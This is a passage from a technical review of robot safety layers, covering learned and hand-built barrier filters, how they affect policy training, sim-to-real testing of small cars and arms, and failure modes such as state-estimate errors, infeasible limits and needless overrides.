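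This layer is a neural network trained to imitate a hand-built one. In simulation, a barrier function that used the exact positions of all obstacles corrected the nominal commands. The network learned to reproduce these corrections from three camera images, the robot's speed and the nominal command. Most commands need no correction, so the network could have scored well by never correcting any. To prevent this, the researchers also trained it to recognize whether a person was in view.

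Adding up the results for all places and policies gives:

| Outcome | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 37 | 62 |
| Hit a fixed obstacle | 22 | 9 |
| Hit a person | 29 | 10 |
| Ran out of time | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 90 | 90 |

The layer reduced collisions from 51 to 19 (63%). The share of trials without a collision rose from 43% (95% Wilson interval 34–54%) to 79% (69–86%). The share rose for every policy in every place, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually bad controller. But the network had trained on detailed simulations of these same three places, so the trials don't show how well it would work elsewhere.

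The researchers did not count manual interventions, but the table allows a rough estimate. On a long drive, a person would probably have to help after each collision and each time the robot got stuck. By that measure, 53 trials would have needed help without the layer and 28 with it, a reduction of 47%. This is smaller than the reduction in collisions because the layer sometimes slowed the robot so much that it ran out of time.

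Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, tested learned reachability layers on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 m tall. The robot had to walk past a bin in ten different layouts, with the layer on. Li compared layers that used a camera, a laser scanner (lidar) or both. After a first round of tests, the layers trained further on recordings from the physical robot:

| Sensors | Collisions before further training | Collisions after | Goals reached after | Override rate after |
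|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 42.5% |
| Lidar | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 39.1% |
| Both | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 31.5% |

The camera-only layer had the highest override rate but still had the most collisions. With only ten runs per version, the numbers are imprecise, since one collision in ten is compatible with a true collision rate from 2% to 40%.

Without a safety layer, the robot had a collision rate of 100%, because Li designed the test with the bin in its path.

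*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) has a similar limitation because its nominal policy was undertrained. In four simulated traffic scenarios, that policy alone averaged between 7 and 28.6 collisions per 30-second run, and adding a hand-built barrier layer prevented all of them. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) goes further by having a professional driver try to steer a full-size car out of its corridor. Such tests can show whether a layer stops bad commands, but they are a poor way to estimate how many crashes it would prevent in normal use, since a competent controller makes far fewer dangerous mistakes.

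### Making emergency stops rarer

In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tried to reduce emergency stops without making the robot any less safe. Their hand-built safety layer checks at every time step whether the robot could still stop safely after moving a little further. If not, the robot stops at once.

A learned command usually lasts for several time steps, so the robot may start a movement and then have to break it off. The researchers therefore added an earlier check. Before the robot starts to move, the layer tests the whole movement followed by a stop. If the movement fails the test, the layer chooses another command in one of two ways:

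- *Replacement* tries random commands until one passes.
- *Projection* looks for a safe target close to the one the policy chose.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to reach a target near a moving person. Emergency stops fell from 2.5% of the policy's commands to about 0.25% with either replacement or projection. Replacement did not reduce task performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. In simpler navigation tasks, replacement worked less well because its random search often found no safe command. The researchers also ran the policies on a physical arm but present those results only as a video.

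These figures count only emergency stops. Replacing a command is also an override, so the total override rate may have fallen much less, or not at all. In practice, the layer helps by making a small change early, which avoids an abrupt stop later.

A simpler idea is to penalize the policy for each emergency stop so it learns to avoid them. Thumm and colleagues found the penalty hard to tune. In one navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on the number of stops. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy avoided stops above all else and performed much worse at the task.

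### Does a policy come to depend on its layer?

A policy that trains behind a layer never experiences the full consequences of its worst commands. It may therefore learn to leave difficult moments to the layer and drive badly without it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, acknowledge this risk. Their remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of each correction:

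adjusted reward = reward − α · ‖proposed command − executed command‖²

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, a correction of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.01 points and a correction of 0.5 adds 0.25. The penalty therefore strongly discourages commands that need a large correction, but has little effect on commands that need a tiny one.

The most direct way to test whether a policy depends on its safety layer is to remove the layer. In the high-speed F1TENTH study, policies trained with the supervisor completed all their test laps on the simulated Monaco track without it, while conventionally trained policies completed 45%. The supervisor-trained policies were slower, however. They usually drove at 3 to 4 m/s, while the conventional policies stayed close to the 5 m/s limit almost all the time.

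The penalty for overrides probably explains why these policies did not become dependent on the safety layer. In the constant-speed experiments, it was the only reward signal, so dangerous commands brought the policy no benefit. When a policy is also rewarded for its task, the penalty is harder to balance against that reward, as the experiments by Thumm and colleagues show.

The racing studies also support the claim that a safety layer speeds up learning. The high-speed policies trained for 10,000 steps with the supervisor and 50,000 without it. But the supervisor relies on a map of the track and a model of the car, and conventional training uses neither to correct commands. The two methods also used different rewards. It is therefore unclear how much of the fivefold difference comes from the overrides. A fairer test would give conventional training the same penalty whenever the car left the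 viability kernel, without correcting its course.

A safety layer can also become less strict as the policy improves. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025), a racing car learns on board with a limit on its heading error. The limit widens after each successful lap and narrows when the car leaves the track. This keeps the car close to its reference path early in training and later gives the policy more freedom to find a faster one.

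There is more evidence for the opposite problem, in which a policy trained without a layer copes badly with one, as in the candy task. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues demonstrated this with a hand-built layer on a small physical drone. A policy trained without the layer followed its planned path poorly once the layer was on, whereas a policy trained with it flew more smoothly and accurately. One reason is chattering, where the policy repeatedly pushes toward a limit and the layer pushes it back.

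*Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) found a similar problem on a physical robot arm that learned by imitation. A safety layer based on the geometry of the arm and the obstacle kept the arm safe with every policy tested, but the arm completed its tasks reliably only if the policy had learned from more varied demonstrations.

The hand-built layer in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) slows the arm when a person is near but keeps it on the path the policy planned, which avoids pushing it into unfamiliar positions. In tests on physical robots without the layer, the policies completed the task in 79% of runs on average, but never without a safety violation. With the layer on, no violations occurred. This approach suits an arm that can wait for a person to move away, but it would not help a car drifting out of its lane, which has to change its path.

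Training with the layer in mind can recover the lost performance. In *SAGE* (2026), simulated robots worked with a person to carry a load. Adding a barrier layer reduced collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand time steps, but task success fell from 67.3% to 59.3%. A training method designed around the layer raised success to 71.0% and reduced collisions further, to 0.5 per thousand steps, with the layer still on in the final test.

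Theory also supports keeping the layer on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a layer need not limit what a policy can eventually achieve, provided that it leaves enough safe commands available and that the same layer operates during and after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies this principle with a learned layer. Its policies train with overrides in effect and learn strategies that avoid unnecessary ones.

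Dependence on the safety layer is acceptable while the layer works, but it becomes dangerous if the policy has never learned to operate without the layer and the layer fails, for example because it has lost track of the robot's position. A policy trained with a safety layer needs testing with the layer on, to measure how safe the complete system is, and with it off, to find out what would happen if the layer failed.

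## Do results from simulation hold on a physical robot?

In simulation, researchers can start thousands of trials from the same state, run many at once without damaging hardware in a crash, and know the robot's exact position at every moment. But a simulator contains only the physics and sensor behavior that its developers built into it.

On a physical robot, commands take effect after a delay, sensors pick up noise, tires wear and the battery runs down. No two starts are exactly alike. Each trial also takes time and risks damage, so hardware tests cover few situations. *Race to Recovery*, for example, used three starting states on hardware, compared with a grid of 294 in simulation.

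The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a robot's behavior in simulation and its behavior on hardware. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this gap can mislead testers. A robot can pass tests in simulation that it would fail in reality, which creates false confidence. It can also fail in simulation in ways that never happen on hardware, which raises false alarms. For a safety layer, false confidence is usually worse, since the failure stays hidden until the robot is in use.

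### Matched tests on a small car

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compares lane-keeping tests on a physical car with the same tests on its simulated copy, or digital twin. The car was a Donkey Car, an open-source model at 1:16 scale, and it drove at up to 1.4 m/s on an indoor track 11 m long and 52 cm wide. The researchers built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one and matched the camera, frame rate and steering range. The car had no safety layer, so the tests measured only the driving networks.

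The researchers tested three network designs: DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. They trained each design twice, once on 30 laps of human driving in the simulator and once on 30 laps on the physical track. Every comparison between simulator and track therefore involves two separately trained networks, so some of the differences may come from the training data. Under normal conditions, all six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the road.

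The researchers compared three measurements:

- *Steering angle*, the network's output.
- *Lateral deviation*, or cross-track error. The simulator provides it exactly, but the physical car had no sensor for it. The researchers trained another network to estimate it from camera images, with an average error of 2.3 cm.
- *Predictive uncertainty*, which is how much the steering output varies when random parts of the network are switched off. A large variation suggests that the network is unsure.

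Steering angles did not differ significantly between simulation and hardware. Cross-track error differed significantly for all three designs, though the differences ranged from negligible to large. The physical car drove less smoothly, and its networks were more uncertain. Stocco and colleagues attribute this to noisier images and to the delay between the network's output and the car's response. They also point out that anyone comparing only steering angles would have wrongly concluded that driving behavior carried over.

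### Which failures carried over

Next, the researchers altered the camera images while the car drove. They used 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at five strengths. With three networks, this made 285 tests of one lap each in both settings:

| Outcome with corrupted images | Simulation | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the road | 88 | 79 |
| Left the road, returned and finished the lap | 45 | 15 |
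| Left the road and did not return | 152 | 191 |

The car left the road in a similar share of simulated laps (69%) and physical laps (72%). It returned to the road in 45 of the 197 simulated laps where it had left (23%), but in only 15 of the 206 physical ones (7%). The recovery rate was lower on the physical car for all three network designs. A simulator can therefore nearly match the physical failure rate and still greatly overestimate how often the car recovers.

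Stocco and colleagues also gave each lap a severity score, based on how early in the lap the car left the road and whether it returned. The score was the same in simulation and on the physical car in 165 of the 285 tests (58%), worse on the physical car in 76, and worse in simulation in 44. The 58% includes tests in which the car stayed on the road in both settings, so it is not the share of failures that carried over.

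Adversarial images, which contain a pattern calculated to mislead the network, gave the opposite result. Severity was the same in simulation and on the physical car in 20 of 36 tests, and worse in simulation in the other 16. Chauffeur finished all 12 laps on the physical car but only 8 in simulation, and it left the road during 4 of those 8. Clean simulated images are probably easier to manipulate than noisy real ones.

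In a further analysis, the physical car failed 25 (29%) of 86 tests that the networks had passed in simulation. To find such failures with less hardware testing, the researchers selected the tests in which the simulated network's uncertainty was above the median. These 42 tests included 21 of the 25 failures, whereas 42 tests chosen at random would have included about 12. Uncertainty is therefore a good way to decide what to test first on hardware. It cannot replace the hardware tests, because the car left the road and did not return in all four failures outside this selection.

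### Combining two simulators

Two simulators with different physics might not share the same flaws. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with two "digital siblings": BeamNG, which models how a car's body flexes, and a simpler simulator from the education company Udacity. The goal was to predict failures of a physical car, but the study used the Donkey Car's digital twin instead of the car itself.

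A search program generated 10,260 tests, repeatedly changing the roads to bring the car closer to the edge. The researchers grouped the roads by their number of bends and their curvature, then ran every road in both simulators. For each group, they multiplied the two failure rates:

p = p₁ × p₂

If the car fails on every road of a group in one simulator and on none in the other, the combined method predicts no failure. On one group of roads with three bends, the car failed in only one of the two simulators, Udacity. The prediction of no failure was right, because the car did not fail on these roads in the digital twin.

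The table gives the Pearson correlation between each prediction and the failure rates in the digital twin. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of numbers lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. "Realistic" means a neural network made the simulated images look like photographs.

| Network | Images | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | Simulated | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
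| Chauffeur | Simulated | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch | Simulated | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| DAVE-2 | Realistic | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur | Realistic | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch | Realistic | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The combined prediction had the highest correlation in four of six cases, but mostly by a small margin. The correlations were also lower with realistic images, which are closer to what a physical camera records.

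Multiplying the rates from different simulators reduces false alarms but adds false confidence, because the prediction drops to zero if even one simulator misses a failure. This makes multiplication reasonable for choosing which failures to investigate first, but a poor way to decide whether a car is safe.

It also remains unclear whether results from the twin hold on the physical car. Biagiola and colleagues support their use of the twin by citing earlier tests in which steering angles matched between the twin and the car, but cross-track error did not match in those tests. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note that agreement between simulators does not establish agreement with physical results.

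### A simulator built from recorded drives

*VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reduced the difference in appearance between simulation and reality by building a simulator from about three hours of real driving. When the virtual car leaves the recorded path, the program finds the nearest recorded image, reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and renders it from the car's new position. It does the same for lidar and for event cameras, which register only changes in brightness.

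This can produce the training examples that normal recordings lack. The researchers placed the virtual car off center and at an angle, and a program that knew the car's exact position supplied the correct steering. They compared policies trained this way with policies trained only to imitate the recordings.

In simulation, a crash meant moving more than 2 m sideways from the human driver's path. The researchers measured crash rates under six conditions, such as night, rain and rural roads. They also tested whether each policy could recover from starts 2 m off center and turned by 30°, and they report those results alongside the track tests:

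| Sensor | Simulated crash rate, recordings only | Simulated crash rate, trained in VISTA | Recovery rate, recordings only | Recovery rate, trained in VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1–15% | 0–1% | 27% | 90% |
| Lidar | 33–73% | 15–43% | 16% | 83% |
| Event camera | 49–83% | 5–44% | 0% | 90% |

The policies then drove a full-size Lexus on a test track, with three trials each. The safety driver took over once the car left the road. This rule leaves little to the driver's judgment and makes the number of takeovers easier to compare with the number of simulated crashes. The two counts still measure different things, since a car on a wide road can be 2 m from the human's path without leaving the road.

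With the event camera, the policy trained only on recordings needed 28.0 interventions on average, and the policy trained in VISTA needed 18.0. An event camera's image depends on the car's own motion, so a policy can learn to infer the current steering from the image instead of following the road. Adding random steering movements to the training broke this link and cut the average to 6.5 interventions. The policies trained in VISTA also did much better on the track with the camera and with lidar, which matched the simulation results.

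It is less clear whether the simulated ranking of sensors held on the test track, because the answer depends on which simulated condition best matches the track. Among the policies trained in VISTA, the event-camera policy crashed less often than the lidar policy in four of the six simulated conditions, but it needed far more interventions on the track. On simulated rural roads, the lidar policy did better, as it did on the track, with a crash rate of 15% compared with 44% for the event-camera policy.

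The experiment also shows why closed-loop tests matter. The imitation policies' steering was closer to the human's in 17 of 18 comparisons on recorded data, but they drove worse once their own steering determined what came next.

### Separating the causes

A mismatch between simulation and reality can come from the sensors, the car's response to commands, or both. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) separated these two sources by adding two settings between pure simulation and the real world. In one, the physical Donkey Car drove while its software received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects inserted.

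They tested a camera-based network and a conventional lidar-based program. Unlike in the 2021 tests, the same trained network drove in every setting. The table shows how often the car hit an obstacle or left the lane:

| System and course | Physical car, real sensor data | Simulation | Physical car, simulated sensor data | Physical car, mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
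| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

All 5 failures in the 29 simulated runs occurred where the physical car never failed, although the physical car had a similar total of 7 failures in 29 runs. Mixed reality matched the physical failure count in every row.

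Sensing caused most of the mismatch. When the researchers gave the lidar program the exact obstacle positions, it completed all eight runs on the hard course, both in simulation and on the physical car. They made only a few runs, with a small car and a fairly plain simulator, so the mismatch may be smaller with industrial tools.

### Four remedies and their limits

*System identification* means measuring how the robot responds to known commands and adjusting the simulator until it responds the same way. In its simplest form, engineers choose the parameters θ, such as mass and friction, that minimize

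Σ ‖x_real(t) − x_sim(t, θ)‖²

where x_real and x_sim are the measured and simulated positions at time t.

A simulator tuned on some maneuvers can be inaccurate for others. In the Donkey Car tests, the simulated car turned with an average radius of 0.98 m in both directions, while the physical car needed 1.14 m to the right and 1.79 m to the left. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco suspect that the simulator's developers had tuned it on right turns. A safety layer that relied on this simulator could wait until the car was 1.2 m from a wall before steering left, and the physical car would hit the wall. The correct parameters also change during use. Stocco and colleagues recharged their car whenever the battery voltage fell below 11.8 V, because it drove worse at lower voltages.

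*Actuator-delay modeling* makes each simulated command take effect τ seconds late:

applied command(t) = command(t − τ)

A car at 2 m/s with a delay of 0.1 seconds travels 20 cm before its steering responds. A safety layer can allow for this by starting its prediction from where the car will be when the steering responds. But a fixed delay τ doesn't account for occasional long delays, which may matter most near the edge of the lane. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the whole distribution of delays and showing how performance changes as delay and noise increase.

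With *randomized physics*, each training trial uses different values for friction, mass or delay, so the policy has to work across a range of conditions. This helps when engineers don't know the exact values. But a policy trained with friction between 0.5 and 0.9 may fail on a floor with friction of 0.2, and a very wide range can make the policy needlessly cautious. Randomization also can't add an effect that the simulator doesn't model, such as a camera that shifts in its mount.

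*Training on the robot itself* includes the real delays and friction from the start, as with the F1TENTH car described earlier. It is slow, wears out the robot, and needs crash protection in place before learning begins, such as that car's supervisor. The policy also learns from only one robot in one place.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies on the gap between simulation and reality in driving tests and found that 179 tried to reduce it. They warn that an improvement over an uncorrected simulator does not show that the remaining gap is acceptable. The accuracy a simulator needs depends on its purpose. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator can be adequate for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception.

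### How well simulated scores predict physical ones

Recent studies of robot arms report high correlations between simulated and physical scores. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a neural network that generates the next camera image after each command. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that RoboWorld's scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with a ranking based on physical trials. *WorldComposer* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and physical success rates.

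Simulated success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with physical ones. If three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated trials but in 60%, 50% and 40% of physical ones, the correlation is 1. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in simulation than on hardware from identical starts. A video-based simulator described in *When the World Is the Test Suite* underestimated success, although its results had a correlation of 0.86 with physical ones.

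Correlation can also be high because the policies differ widely, even if the simulator doesn't separate two similar ones. *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore also reports a measure of ranking errors. Each policy's error is the largest difference in physical score between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. The measure is the average of these errors over all policies. Suppose three policies have physical success rates of 80%, 75% and 40%. If the simulator swaps the first two, the measure is (5 + 5 + 0) / 3, or about 3 percentage points. If it swaps the last two, the measure is about 23 percentage points.

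These results are encouraging for choosing between policies, but they concern how often an arm completes a task. The Donkey Car laps suggest that recovery can transfer much worse than overall success or failure.

### Correcting simulation with a few hardware trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of paired trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Each pair consists of a hardware trial and a simulated trial with the same setup. In one version of the method, the estimate is

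average of (hardware − simulation) over the pairs + average of the additional simulated trials

Suppose researchers test a car's recovery from 40 starts in both settings, with these invented results:

| | Recovered on hardware | Failed on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered in simulation | 25 | 7 |
| Failed in simulation | 1 | 7 |

On the 40 starts, the recovery rate is 80% in simulation and 65% on hardware, so the correction is −15 percentage points. If the car recovers in 84% of 1,000 additional simulated trials, the estimated physical rate is 69%. This is higher than the 65% measured directly because the 40 starts were slightly harder than average, at least in simulation.

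The hardware trials alone give a margin of about 15 points either way, using the simple formula for a 95% interval. Combining them with the thousand simulated trials reduces the margin to about 13 points. Reaching that margin with hardware alone would take about 50 trials, so the simulation saves only about ten physical trials. Badithela and colleagues used a more rigorous formula in their own experiments with robot arms and saved 20–25% of hardware trials.

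The benefit depends on how often simulation and hardware give the same result from the same start. If they had disagreed 14 times instead of 8, with the same two recovery rates, the margin would grow to about 18 points, which is worse than with hardware alone. Badithela and colleagues also report a case where the gap between simulation and hardware was too large for simulation to help. *Sim2Val* (2025) applies a related method to self-driving cars and a four-legged robot.

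### What a fair paired test would report

A fair test uses the same controller, safety layer, time limit and definition of recovery in simulation and on the physical robot. To match the starting states, researchers can run the physical trial first, measure the state it started in and then start the simulation from that state.

The report should contain the full table of outcomes, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues recommend, because a single agreement rate doesn't show whether simulation overestimates or underestimates recovery. In the invented example, simulation and hardware agree in 80% of trials, but 7 of the 32 simulated recoveries (22%) failed on hardware, while only 1 of the 8 simulated failures was a recovery on hardware.

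Some disagreement between simulation and hardware is unavoidable. If the physical car has a 50% chance of recovering from a given start, two hardware runs from that start will disagree half the time, and even a perfect simulator would disagree with a hardware run just as often. Researchers therefore need to repeat hardware runs from similar starts and report these borderline cases separately from routine ones.

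The report should also give the safety layer's override rate in simulation and on hardware. If recovery rates match but the layer overrides twice as many commands on hardware, the simulation leaves out something that affects how the robot drives. The report should include the rule for when a person takes over, the distribution of delays, and the condition of the battery and tires. It should also list the versions of the software, simulator and sensors, because researchers may have to repeat the comparison if any of these change.

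## Why do safety layers fail in difficult cases?

A safety layer can fail even if it behaves the same in simulation and on hardware. It may estimate the robot's position incorrectly, find no command that satisfies all its limits, block safe commands, fail to detect a danger, or switch control so abruptly that it disrupts the robot. Whether a test reveals these failures depends on what researchers measure.

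### Wrong state estimates

A barrier function limits commands based on the robot's position, which a car with only a camera has to estimate from images. In *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured how much those estimates matter. Their neural network uses each front-camera image to estimate the car's speed, steering angle, cross-track error and heading error, and the position of any obstacle. A barrier layer with learned parameters, the BarrierNet design described earlier, then corrects the acceleration and steering commands.

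For obstacles, the barrier is a circle that the car's center must not enter:

b = Δs² + (d − d_obs)² − r²

Here Δs is the distance along the road to the obstacle, d is the car's cross-track error, d_obs is the obstacle's sideways distance from the lane center, and r is the radius of the circle.

The researchers trained the network on about 400,000 images from the VISTA simulator, which they had built from about two hours of real driving. They then tested three versions in the same simulator:

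| Version | Crash rate | Closest distance to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier layer | 53% | 0.43 m |
| Barrier layer, positions estimated from the camera | 28% | 0.55 m |
| Barrier layer, true obstacle positions | 3% | 0.61 m |

The layer prevented about half of the crashes, and replacing the camera's position estimates with true positions prevented nearly nine tenths of the rest. Most of the remaining crashes therefore came from the camera estimates, not from the barrier rule. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the last 3% came from small errors in the model of the car's motion and from the gaps between control steps.

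Crashes generally became more common as the estimates got worse. Errors in the obstacle's sideways position did the most harm because they can make the layer steer the wrong way. Suppose the car is at the lane center and the obstacle is 1 m to the right, but the network places it 1 m to the left. The term (d − d_obs)² equals 1 in both cases, so the layer judges the distance correctly, but to increase b it steers right, toward the obstacle.

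The researchers also drove a full-size Lexus on a snow-covered rural test site. Most of the obstacles were virtual cars added with augmented reality, and only a few tests used a real parked car. Sunlight reflecting off the ice made the road edges hard even for people to recognize, and the tires slipped. Without the lane-keeping barriers, the car was more likely to leave the road in sharp turns. In one obstacle test, the barrier layer corrected a network command that would not have avoided the car ahead. In another, heavy snow at the roadside slowed the car's return to the road even with the steering turned fully left.

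The researchers plotted the physical car's paths with and without the barriers but gave no crash rates or intervention counts for it. The halved crash rate comes from simulation only.

A safety layer with a formal guarantee can still fail if its state estimate is wrong. A barrier function guarantees that b never becomes negative if b is not negative at the start and every command obeys the barrier rule. But the layer checks both conditions at the estimated state, which may differ from the real one. In the earlier lane example, the car had to stay within 1 m of the center line. If the camera always places the car 0.3 m too close to the center, the layer keeps the estimated distance below 1 m, but the real car can drift to 1.3 m. Engineers could tighten the limit to 0.7 m, but this restores the guarantee only if the estimation error never exceeds 0.3 m. That is hard to establish for a neural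 network, especially on roads unlike those in its training data.

This failure may not be visible in the layer's own log, which contains estimated positions and can show a positive b throughout a crash. Researchers can detect it by running the same test with estimated and with true positions. On hardware, they need an independent measurement, such as the high-precision GPS on the Lexus. They can't detect it in a simulation that gives the layer only exact positions.

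### No command satisfies every limit

Most safety layers enforce several limits at once, and these can conflict. For example, an obstacle ahead may require a car to brake at 5 m/s² or more, while a truck close behind makes braking harder than 4 m/s² unsafe. The car can obey either limit, but not both. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) warns that testing barrier functions one at a time does not show that a robot can satisfy them together.

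Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, measure how close a robot is to such a conflict. Each limit i has the form cᵢ · u ≥ βᵢ, where u is the command, and the margin is

γ = max over u of min over i of (cᵢ · u − βᵢ)

For each command the robot can carry out, the formula calculates the room to spare on the tightest limit. γ is the largest of these values, so if it is negative, no command satisfies every limit. In the braking example, the best compromise is to brake at 4.5 m/s², which misses both limits by 0.5 m/s², so γ is −0.5 m/s².

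The margin γ can disappear suddenly. In one simulated case, a drone had to stay within 500 m of two radio stations while flying away from them at about 20 m/s. With an ordinary barrier layer, γ fell from 12.0 to −0.19 m/s² in one half-second step. At that point, the drone could still have satisfied either distance limit, but not both.

Yang and He therefore have the layer predict γ one step ahead for nine commands, ranging from the ordinary layer's choice to the command with the largest margin. The layer then picks the command closest to the ordinary choice among those that keep γ above a set level. In the two-station case, this kept γ at 1.46 m/s² after the next step. But the gain could not have lasted, because the drone would need about 105 m to stop at its maximum braking of 2 m/s² and had only about 51 m of range left.

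In a longer and more convincing test, four simulated drones had to form a radio chain to a ship, with no link longer than 850 m and no two drones closer than 10 m. The ordinary layer ran out of allowed commands in all 20 runs, about 32 seconds into the flight. The new version first changed a command one to two seconds before that point and completed all 20 runs. But the runs started from small variations of a single position, so they show that the result is repeatable but don't show whether it holds for other tasks.

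The layer must output a command even when no allowed one exists. Many designs therefore add a slack variable, which lets the layer break a limit for a penalty. This always produces a command but no longer guarantees a safe one, as *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains. Larger safety margins can make conflicts more common because they require stronger braking or steering. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) describes this problem for robots whose exact dynamics are unknown. *SC3BF* (2026) proves that, for a vehicle with limited acceleration and steering, engineers can tune its barrier so that an allowed command exists in every state the barrier counts as safe.

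Xiao and colleagues found that conflicts between a learned layer's barriers and the car's physical limits could interrupt training. They suggest relaxing the physical limits during training and restoring them afterwards, but note that unfamiliar images could still leave the finished layer without an allowed command.

*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a safety layer found no allowed command in simulated cruise control. The car had to keep a gap of 3 m plus the distance it covers in 1.5 seconds. When the layer found no allowed command, it braked as hard as possible. In a test of 90,000 time steps, no allowed command existed in 812. In another 412, one existed but the layer's optimization program failed to find it.

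Together, these steps make up only 1.4% of all steps, but they occurred in 140 of the 180 episodes. None of them involved a collision, although the gap was too short in 439 of the 812 steps without an allowed command. The share of episodes with at least one such step therefore shows this failure more clearly than the share of steps.

Collision counts can also hide failures to keep the required gap. In a larger comparison, the driving policies collided in 904 of 2,400 episodes without a safety layer and in none with any of the eight versions tested. But the car kept the required gap throughout in anywhere from 1,437 to 2,375 episodes, depending on the version. These layers also used exact positions from the simulator, so the comparison didn't include the estimation errors that caused most of the remaining crashes in the camera study.

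### Dangers between two control steps

A layer that checks only the robot's predicted position at each time step can miss collisions between steps. A drone that flies at 10 m/s and checks its commands ten times a second moves 1 m between checks. It can hit a thin pole that stands between two consecutive positions even though both positions are clear. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) points out this weakness in barrier functions that apply only at sample times and uses a version that covers the time between them.

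The remedy is to add enough margin to cover anything that could happen before the next check. For the drone, ignoring its size, half a meter of clearance at every checked position would be enough, because every point on a straight 1 m path is within half a meter of one end. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves that a stricter barrier rule can protect a robot near a person throughout each interval between checks. However, the simple form of the rule requires information about how the person will move, which a real robot does not have.

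A log that records one position per control step misses violations that occur between steps. Researchers can find them by running the simulator's physics at a much finer time step than the controller, or by recording contact with a separate sensor.

### Needless overrides

In the maze experiment described earlier, the safety layers rejected many safe commands. Mootz and colleagues traced much of this to the latent state that a layer receives in place of the full image. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have nearly the same latent state, the layer can hardly distinguish them, so it has to reject commands in both to avoid missing dangers.

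The researchers measured this problem by sorting recorded moves into cells, each containing moves with similar latent states and commands. They defined overlap as the share of safe moves that are in a cell with at least one dangerous move. If a cell contains 99 safe moves and one dangerous one, a layer that makes one decision per cell has to refuse all 100 to prevent the dangerous one. The researchers proved that to block every recorded dangerous move, such a layer must refuse a share of safe moves at least as large as the overlap.

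They compared three designs, which differ in how the layer learns from moves labeled as safe or dangerous. A classifier can learn from the labels after the world model is finished, the labels can enter the training of the world model itself, or a separate network can learn from the labels alone. The researchers set each layer's threshold to miss about 2% of dangers:

| Design | Overlap | Safe commands refused | Goals reached | Stopped before the goal | Collisions |
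|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | – | – | 72% | 0% | 48% |
| Classifier on the finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 61% | 4% |
| Labels in the world model's training | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 68% | 1% |
| Separate safety network | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 22% | 7% |

The goal and stop figures cover the 109 episodes with a reachable goal, and the collision figures cover all 150. The layer with the separate network let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a layer. The other two layers stopped the ball before the goal in most episodes, because the ball braked each time a layer rejected a command and the planner often failed to find one that the layer would accept.

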